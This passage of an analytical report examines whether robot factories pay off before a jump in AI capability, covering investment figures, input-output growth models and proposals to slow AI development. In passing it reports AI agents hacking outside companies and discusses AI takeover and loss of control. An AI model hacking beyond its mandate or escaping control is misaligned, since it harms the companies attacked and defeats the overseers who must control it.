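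The robot costs far more to own than a factory building of the same value. Suppose $60,000 worth of building loses 5 per cent of its value a year and a jump in capability would not harm it. At 10 per cent interest, owning it costs $9,000 a year. Owning the $60,000 robot, with a 30 per cent yearly chance of obsolescence, costs $54,000 a year.

Someone unsure when a jump will come could therefore put up the factory building and connect it to the grid first, then order the robots and specialised machinery as late as possible. This would also shorten the lead time once robots became useful, but the building would earn nothing while it stood empty. This approach also assumes that owners keep their property through the jump, which they might not if people lost control of AI.

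Existing equipment could even become more valuable for a time. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers once AGI arrives. He thinks that in the short run, the prices of physical goods would rise and underused factories would produce more. A company that already had a working robot factory would do very well. However, his analysis deliberately leaves out superintelligence and new technology, so it supports owning a factory when AGI arrives but not necessarily through the jump that might follow.

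### What investors did in 2026

Investors put far more money into robotics in 2026 than the year before. McKinsey estimates, according to MixNews, that general-purpose robotics attracted about $21 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about $9 billion in all of 2025. That is about three and a half times as much per month. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* cites figures from the data firm Crunchbase showing that venture capital for robotics start-ups rose from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Forty-five robotics companies reached a valuation of $1 billion for the first time during 2026.

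Some of this money is going into factories. Agile Robots, based in Munich, raised $500 million in November at a valuation of $8.5 billion. It had already opened a plant nearby with a planned capacity of up to 10,000 legged or wheeled humanoids a year, according to Kiến Thức's *Agile Robots đặt cược vào robot hình người ứng dụng thực tế*. Schaeffler, which makes robot components, reported about €400 million of orders from humanoid makers. How much of that becomes sales depends on how many robots Schaeffler's customers build, according to MixNews.

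High valuations are weak evidence that robots pay for themselves. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) compares Figure, which investors valued at $39 billion after it had shipped about 150 robots, with FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots. FANUC's shares were worth about $36 billion, though it had about $5.5 billion in yearly revenue and more than a million robots in use. Figure's investors do not need its current robots to earn much, because they can accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of owning part of a very large business.

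Investors may also become more demanding. The MixNews article predicts that in 2027 they will pay more attention to how long robots run without stopping, how often people have to step in, and what each operation costs. A company whose machine does one job for several customers could then raise money more easily than one whose humanoid does dozens of jobs but needs engineers at every new site. The first company is also more likely to pay its investors back before a jump in capability.

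Data centres compete with robot factories for this money, which raises r in the rule, because an investor who buys robots gives up what the best alternative would have earned. If data centres returned 30 per cent a year instead of 10, the yearly cost of the $60,000 robot would rise from $36,000 to $48,000. The competition would probably be fiercest just before a jump, when AI was improving fastest. Some investors back both industries, though. SoftBank led the investment in Agile Robots, and the chip company Nvidia took part.

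### What customers did

Customers have been much more cautious than investors. Factories installed just over 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The total in use rose by 9 per cent to five million. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That implies steady growth of about 7 per cent a year, with no rush to buy robots before or after a breakthrough.

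Adoption also varies widely by country. China installed 354,000 robots, or 59 per cent of the total, and its installations grew by a fifth. Installations grew 12 per cent in the United States to about 38,500, but fell 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany. Weak demand for their products may explain some of the decline in Japanese and German firms' installations. Unfamiliarity can't explain it, since these firms know industrial robots well.

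The federation also counted humanoids for the first time and found that companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. This is less than half of Counterpoint's figure, partly because the federation leaves out consumer and military robots. Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, had a few humanoids or at most a few dozen in their plants.

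Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders, nearly five times the federation's count for the whole industry in 2025. But customers can often cancel a pre-order, so it may show only that they want a place in the queue. Smart Industry's *Adoption of automation, AI-powered tools accelerating across sectors, survey shows* reports on a survey of 400 American business leaders by the robot company RobCo, in which nearly 95 per cent of industrial businesses planned to introduce new automation within three years. "Automation" there includes office processes as well as factory work, and the plans are not binding.

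The gap between money raised and robots at work is consistent with investors betting on better robots and customers waiting for them. Early investment helps with one part of the timing problem, because factories may be ready before robots are useful. But if useful robots take too long, investors may lose patience and stop funding the factories.

### Why a government might build at a loss

The returns discussed so far are private, meaning the money that a buyer or manufacturer earns. A government may also want a robot industry for strategic returns, such as military strength or less dependence on foreign suppliers, so it could sensibly pay for robots that no firm would buy.

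In the earlier example, the $60,000 robot costs $6,000 a year more to own than it saves. A government could close that gap for a million robots with $6 billion a year. If firms also thought there was a 30 per cent chance each year that a jump in capability would make their robots obsolete, the gap would grow to $24,000 a year per robot and the subsidy to $24 billion a year. Whether that would be good value depends on how much the government thinks the industry is worth, which a payback calculation can't measure.

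Binder gives a reason to put that value very high. If economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. It would also need few workers to make them, so a small country could outproduce a much larger one that had not automated.

That argument fully applies only to an industry that can grow without human labour. A million warehouse robots would save wages but would give a country little head start if it still imported its gears, motors and chips. A government seeking a strategic return would get more from component factories, machine tools and power stations. These are also less likely than any particular model of robot to become worthless after a jump in capability.

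Governments can help without paying for every machine. A private manufacturer would fear a repeat of the wartime collapse in output when orders stopped, and a government promise to buy a certain number of robots each year would remove much of that risk. China's state-backed robot schools already buy humanoids to train AI, even though the robots save no wages. The International Federation of Robotics expects trade and industrial policy in other countries to bring factories back to places with high wages, where each robot saves more and private buyers need less help.

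## How fast could industry grow once robots build robots?

If machines did all the work of making more machines, industry could probably double in size about once a year with present production methods. It would take several years to reach that pace, because today's economy makes far too little of the machinery and metal that such an industry needs.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, gave some of the boldest early estimates in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to a forum post, *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI*, he thought manufacturers could convert the car industry to make about ten billion general-purpose robots within a few years, more than one for every person alive. According to an AI-generated abstract of a later interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he thought output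 would double every few months while AI and robots copy themselves. Both accounts are second-hand and leave out his calculations. His numbers are far higher than Denain and Rivière's, but their forecast mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, divide the growth of physical industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace those workers, until industry as a whole can copy itself. A network of factories would do this, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. In the third, nanotechnology, extremely small machines assemble things. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster because small objects take less time to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

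Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start after AI has begun improving itself, and to be slower at first. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and documents and screen recordings already show how people do those tasks. AI technology also improves faster than robot technology. The computation AI chips offer per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

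### Two rough routes to a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. Automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought expects to more than make up for the cost of the robots. Davidson and Hadshar reach an estimate of a year or less by assuming that superhuman AI would make the factories two to four times as productive. That gain would not be available before superintelligence, so this method gives a figure closer to two years for the period before superintelligence.

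The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. An industry that doubles every year must pay for all its new factories within the year, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. Factories built in weeks would also cost far more than factories built in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one to two years. Removing the cost of human office work and engineering shortens it to about one year.

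Davidson and Hadshar are somewhat inconsistent about how long the first doublings would take, giving about a year in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of doubling about every two years.

Growth could then accelerate, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would happen within six years of the start.

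Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest plausible doubling time for robots at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also extend the cost trend until there are as many robots as 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. Doublings then take a few hours in their middle case and less than a second in their most aggressive case, which is a good reason not to trust the trend that far.

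### What an input-output table records

In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder bases his estimate on government statistics, mainly the American input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. For example, the table shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much of that aluminium goes into aircraft.

The table covers about 400 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 per cent. The government surveys businesses every five years, and the latest complete table describes 2017.

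The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was correct to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting for an economy much like the one he had measured, while Binder applies the method to an economy with a very different mix of industries.

### From the table to a growth rate

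The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy that makes a single all-purpose product and puts all of it back into production. Its growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Of each dollar of yearly output, a goes to materials and d goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Producing that dollar of output each year requires equipment worth k. Suppose a is 0.4, d is 0.1 and k is 1. Half of the output is then left to build new capacity, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ g, or about 1.4 years. If the same machines ran twice as many hours, each dollar of output would need half as much equipment. Binder assumes that machines wear out with age and not with use, so d would also halve. The growth rate would rise to 1.1 a year, and the doubling time would fall to about seven and a half months.

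With 400 industries, the single numbers become tables:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces, and A, D and K record the materials it uses, the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and the equipment it needs, respectively. Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or growth, leaving nothing for households. In general, only one mix of industries can keep growing at the highest possible rate without any of them running short. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that rate.

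Today's economy grows much more slowly because firms have no reason to build factories that nobody can staff. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow along with the economy. Robots and computers would remove that limit.

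Binder starts with free labour and then adds complications. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Added to the calculation | Doubling time if plants run as they do now | If plants run round the clock, with stops for maintenance | If plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
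| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| New equipment takes a month to start work, and new buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Before subtracting consumption, it would double every nine to fourteen months. The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which is hard to predict. Competition might push saving up. If two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

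The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy grows. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction makes up almost 20 per cent, compared with under 5 per cent today, and machinery rises from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy with plants running round the clock would double in 1.5 years instead of 0.9. These figures don't include the changes in the later rows of the table.

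The computing estimate could be wrong by more than that. Binder assumes that one server, at $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. He bases this on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, for which plausible estimates range over a factor of 10,000. In a discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, though he expects them to fall quickly.

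The result does not depend much on using American data. A coarser calculation that assumes free labour gives doubling times of 1.3 years for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. Binder could not find reliable figures for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment. The calculation treats each country as closed to trade, so it assumes each could make the parts it now imports.

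Present methods also suit human workers better than robots. Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or lorries with driver's cabs. They could also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since the economy would soon grow so much that a machine built to last thirty years would be a tiny part of it for most of that time. Some old methods might become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which could save money if robot labour were cheap. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing the offices and least sure how far firms could go with cheaper machines.

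### Getting there from today's economy

The one-year doubling time applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. To see how long the change might take, Binder first uses a simple model. Investors build a fully automated sector from nothing. It reinvests all its output and grows at rate g, while the ordinary economy stays the same size and gives it a fixed share s of its output every year. If C is the automated sector's capital and Y is the ordinary economy's output, then

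yearly increase in C = gC + sY

Starting from zero, the sector's capital after t years is

C = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. If each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, this happens when C equals kY. Solving for t gives

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s)

Binder takes 13 per cent of output as a rough upper limit for s, because that is about the share the United States now invests in physical capital such as buildings and equipment. With round values of 0.6 for g and 3 for k, the formula gives 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of output, it gives 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.

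Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth therefore adds only about eight years, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Setting k to 3 is a little cautious, because a sector that grows by 0.6 a year purely from its own output needs at most about 1.7 units of capital per unit of output. Using 1.7 would shorten the two times to 3.6 and 11.5 years. But many of the things people use today, such as housing and electricity, need more capital than machinery does, so 3 is reasonable for a sector that eventually has to make them.

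In the model, the automated sector would produce little at first. With 13 per cent investment, it would produce about 6 per cent as much as the ordinary economy after one year, 17 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three. If superintelligence followed AGI within a year, as Davidson expects, nearly all of this growth would come after superintelligence had arrived.

Binder then models the change industry by industry, using a version of the table with 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides what to build while keeping people's consumption at its present level. The best plan invests first in machinery, metals and construction, whatever the planner ultimately wants to produce. Machinery and metal output double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth needs.

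Energy is the slowest of the important sectors to grow. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect towards it, and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Conditions, with no construction delays | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
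|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers, plants run as they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers, plants run round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays and reinvestment rates raise the 2.4-year estimate to between four and five years. If people reinvest half of all output and new capital takes half a year to start work, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30 per cent reinvested and a delay of one year, the first doubling still takes less than seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent doesn't help, because the machinery industry can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most. If plants run round the clock, the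 number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

All these times start from the day when AI and robots can do every job, so they are too optimistic for weaker AI. Even after full automation, investors might take a while to move their money, and the first automated building projects would probably be slow. But Binder mentions that by the time AGI arrives, firms may already have automated a good deal and expanded the production of machinery, which would shorten the transition. A robot boom during the window could therefore speed up later growth even if it fell far short of a self-sufficient industry.

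### If people still have to do some of the work

Full automation is a demanding assumption, but industry could still grow a great deal if automation were nearly complete. Binder points out that workers freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before factories ran out of workers. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

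An industry could therefore grow quickly for a while even if its robots had clumsy hands. If fitting wires took 5 per cent of the labour in making robots, people could do all of it for several years of rapid growth. Moderately capable AI would allow much less growth. If machines could do half the work, production could only double before it needed more people. Even that assumes that workers from other occupations can learn to wire robots and are willing to move to the factories.

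The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but very little about how likely it was. That is fair, because the tables can show how fast machines could reproduce if AI could run them, but not whether or when AI will be able to.

### Chips, copper and oil

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the supply of advanced chips might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long construction times by expanding more. The reader was not convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder acknowledged that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. He also suggested that older kinds of chip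 would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones.

Parts other than chips can also hold up production. An input-output table measures what parts cost, but a shortage of a cheap part, such as the precision gears in robot joints, can stop production as completely as a shortage of an expensive one. Such shortages matter most in the first few years, when suppliers have had little time to expand, so they are a bigger problem for building robots before a steep jump in capability than for Binder's long-run growth rate.

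Raw materials look like a less serious constraint. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Copper is one of the harder cases, since today's ore contains only about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would mine ore with about 0.25 per cent copper, which takes roughly twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. An economy ten times as large would mine ore with about 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

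Manufacturers could switch to aluminium long before that. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Supply is a harder problem for rare-earth magnets. The ones that work at high temperatures contain dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, so a country might run short for political reasons even with plenty left in the ground.

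Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An electric economy would grow more slowly. With plants running round the clock and no construction delays, it would double every 1.4 years on nuclear power or every 1.5 years on solar power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly enough, so solar growth would be slower than he calculated. But the first doubling or two could run largely on fossil fuels.

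### Who would buy it all?

Another reader asked who would want to buy a car every other day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes this objection more formally, arguing that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would soon exceed what people wanted to consume, and profits would collapse.

Lack of demand could end an industrial explosion, but it is unlikely to prevent the first few doublings of physical output, provided that people who lose their jobs still have money to spend. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. Governments might also buy almost unlimited quantities of weapons if they feared falling behind a rival.

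There will always be some demand for human work. People may want a human babysitter or singer, and the price of those services would rise relative to manufactured goods. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) points out that a taste for goods made by people affects how much of the economy's income goes to workers. That taste doesn't stop the output of everything else from doubling every year.

### Why economists expect less

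Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder gives the example of a widely cited analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder says the analysis essentially assumes that AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. In his view, economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. They could easily be right about the next ten years, but their forecasts are little guide to what would happen after AGI.

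Even with full automation, the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the world economy could keep growing by 30 per cent a year, though it expects AI to bring a temporary and possibly dramatic acceleration. Its main reason for doubt is diminishing returns. American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must keep adding researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress. This is a good objection to models in which growth comes from new ideas, but it does not affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can replace workers.

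The same critique argues that adding workers eventually achieves very little, citing Qatar, where employers can hire almost any number of migrants and so each extra worker is worth little to them. But in Binder's model, the number of machines grows along with the number of workers. Doubling only the robots in a factory may not double its output, but doubling robots, factories, mines and power stations together should nearly double total output, as long as good sites and ores remain available.

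The disagreement is also partly about measurement. Binder forecasts physical output and deliberately avoids converting it into GDP. If factories doubled their output every year while the price of each good halved, the total value of sales would stay the same. Physical output is more useful for questions about military strength or the number of robots.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could refuse to allow an automated economy, but Binder thinks this would only delay it. If one American state banned the robots, firms would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up, China could gain a much larger industrial base. If both countries agreed to stop, they would also have to keep every other country from going ahead.

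His argument is about whether the growth ever happens, and the transition formula suggests that a few holdouts would not make it happen quickly. If a country with 1 per cent of world output went ahead alone and invested 13 per cent of its output in an automated sector, it could double its own output in about four and a half years. But its investment would be only 0.13 per cent of world output, so world output would take about twelve years to double. A ban that covered most of the industrial world could therefore keep the industry small for a long time, even if it didn't stop the growth completely.

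Even without a ban, adoption takes time. A speaker in Asterisk's discussion points out that Waymo's self-driving cars basically work, yet the company will need years to expand until most taxis are driverless. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled people. He also argues that a few years of slow adoption are negligible next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Those years matter much more to someone trying to build robots before superintelligence arrives. If AGI came later, superintelligence probably would too, but slow adoption uses up the time between them.

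## What if AI development were slowed on purpose?

Most forecasts of the window assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. Governments or companies could instead choose to delay superintelligence, which many people in 2026 called "pacing". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of AI capability.

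Delaying the strongest AI by x years adds x to W, the length of the window. If the delay also holds back useful robots by y years, then D, the wait for useful robots, grows by y, and builders gain only x − y years of spare time. They benefit only if robots keep improving while the strongest AI is delayed.

### Ten extra years in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for a long delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this deal, which it calls "Plan A", but doesn't expect it to happen. The group intends the effects in the scenario, such as economic growth, as predictions of what the deal would lead to.

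Under the strategy described in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, work on new models stops in 2029, but people keep using the existing ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the US and Chinese governments then track down about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they let companies train stronger AI, under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts and stays there until about 2040.

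This arrangement suits robot builders. AI at that level could do almost any remote job, and Binder argues that such an AI could also run machinery. Plan A therefore delays superintelligence far more than it delays the AI needed to run robots.

By 2035 in the scenario, AI and robots do most of the work in the economy, ITmedia reports. AI has replaced about 85 per cent of human labour, and output roughly doubles each year. Governments confine this growth to closely monitored special economic zones. They also spread robot production and computing power across other countries so that no country or company has a monopoly.

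In Astral Codex Ten's scenario, the American government pays each citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. For about 340 million Americans, the 2035 payment would total about $540 trillion, more than four times what the world now produces in a year. But the dividend is tied to the production of computing power, so its 64-fold rise is a poor guide to the number of robots or factories.

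The growth figures in *AI 2040* look optimistic. It has the economy doubling yearly while people still do some of the work, whereas in Binder's model energy output takes four to five years to double even after machines can do every job. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a more reasonable guess. If they are right, a ten-year delay would probably not produce an industry that grows without human labour, though it could still leave plenty of time for a warehouse robot to pay for itself.

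The delay can't go on indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips could reach a dangerous jump in capability in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make powerful AI cheaper to train, until inspectors could no longer find every computer able to train it.

A more immediate problem is that a deal in 2029 may come too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability as AI improves itself. If the forecast is right, it would happen about two years before the deal.

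### What a shorter delay would buy

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, and over 1,300 employees of leading laboratories later signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower gains in capability, and that the heads of several rival companies agreed. It also reports that developers then signed an accord at the White House, promising to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Evaluators could help check whether companies kept to a slowdown, but Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to impose one.

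Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, make one of the few proposals that includes a number. They suggest limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A.

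An extra year is also a short time in which to build a factory. Denain and Rivière found that Chinese firms usually need 10 to 12 months. A plant ordered there on the first day of the extra year would therefore open near the end of it, while one in most Western countries would still be under construction. The year would mainly help firms that already had a working robot and somewhere to make it.

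The number of robots gained from a one-year delay depends heavily on when the delay comes. In Denain and Rivière's worked example, demand surges at the end of 2027 and output rises from 200,000 humanoids a year to about 10 million three years later. If output grows by a steady percentage, manufacturers make roughly 1.9 million robots in the first two years and 5.6 million in the third. Delaying a jump in capability from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030 would therefore quadruple the number of robots in existence. Delaying it from 2027 to 2028 would add very few, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

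If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers could still close the window. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow the American path. If that larger gap lasted until superintelligence, even a complete American halt would lengthen the world's window by little more than a year.

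The gap might grow, however. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. China might therefore take much longer than the United States to get through the last stages.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers told Nautilus that the resulting pause might last about ten years, the same length as Plan A.

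| Plan | Extra time before superintelligence | AI that people could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap | About one year | Existing models, and new ones that improve more slowly |
| The United States stops alone | 13–14 months, if ChinaTalk's larger gap holds | Existing American models and newer Chinese ones |
| Inference-only chips | About ten years | Existing models |
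| *AI 2040* | Ten years | Existing models at first, then AI up to the level of top human experts |

None of these is close to becoming law. President Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. But Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, as capabilities grow and accidents continue.

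### Would robots have to wait too?

Robot makers build their control models on top of vision-language models, so a freeze on frontier training would cut off one source of improvement.

During a slowdown, firms could still record demonstrations, let robots practise on the job, design stronger fingers and build gear factories, none of which requires a larger language model. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that, given enough data centres, today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. This is more plausible for office work than for robots, most of which were still slower than people in 2026. Under a long freeze at today's level, robots would have to catch up through better hardware and more practice.

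How chip regulation would affect robots depends on where their AI models run. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. Binder's whole robot costs $30,000, so its onboard computer would not be covered, though its maker would still need powerful chips to train the control model.

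Plan A also has a security rule that could hinder the use of AI in robots. It keeps AI that matches top experts inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Such a model could not run inside a factory robot. It might steer robots remotely or help train smaller models for them, but the smaller models would have to leave the guarded site, and regulators would need to decide how capable they could be.

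A cap on capabilities research could help robot makers. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent, and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. With the same number of chips, customers, who could include robot firms, would get about 2.7 times as much computing power. But if regulators counted the training of robot models as capabilities research, the cap would slow robot development.

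Rules that let companies run finished models but not train new ones would be harder on robot companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, includes the option of making AI companies spend all their computing power on inference for a time. If that applied to robot companies too, their robots could keep working and collecting data, but the companies could not train models on it. A ban on new training chips is aimed at frontier developers, so robot companies might be able to use older chips, but the supply they shared would no longer grow.

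If slowing AI development delayed the steep jump in capability by ten years and useful robots by four, builders would have six more years to make robots and factories before the jump. If it delayed the jump by one year and useful robots by eight months, they would gain only four months, which is less time than it takes to build a factory.

### The chips that pile up

Slowing AI research while chip factories keep running could make the eventual jump much steeper. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how much steeper. In *AI 2040*, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The scenario's authors estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

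speed-up = 5ⁿ

where n is the number of tenfold increases. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times as fast, and one that would have taken a year would be over in about two weeks. By 2040 it would go about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. A cheat could also gain from the many new algorithms that companies had published but the deal forbade anyone to use.

A ten-year slowdown that ends within a day still gives robot makers ten years to build, so the steeper jump does not in itself harm them much, but they do lose their warning. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes, while the main arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades. If Plan A had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting ten years would be only about 35 per cent. A firm that expected a jump to follow any collapse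 would treat that 10 per cent as the yearly risk of its robots becoming obsolete. For a robot that loses a fifth of its value each year, adding this risk cuts the longest acceptable payback time from 40 months to 30.

How much danger the extra chips add depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought reasons that if an ordinary takeoff were almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a software-driven jump, a vast stockpile would create a new risk.

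The older *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further and argues that slowing down now may be a mistake. Safety researchers, regulators and the public learn most when they have powerful AI in front of them, so time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. One reader guessed that a pause gains about six months now and loses three later. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. If both guesses are right, an early pause would do safety more harm than good, though robot builders would still gain three months overall.

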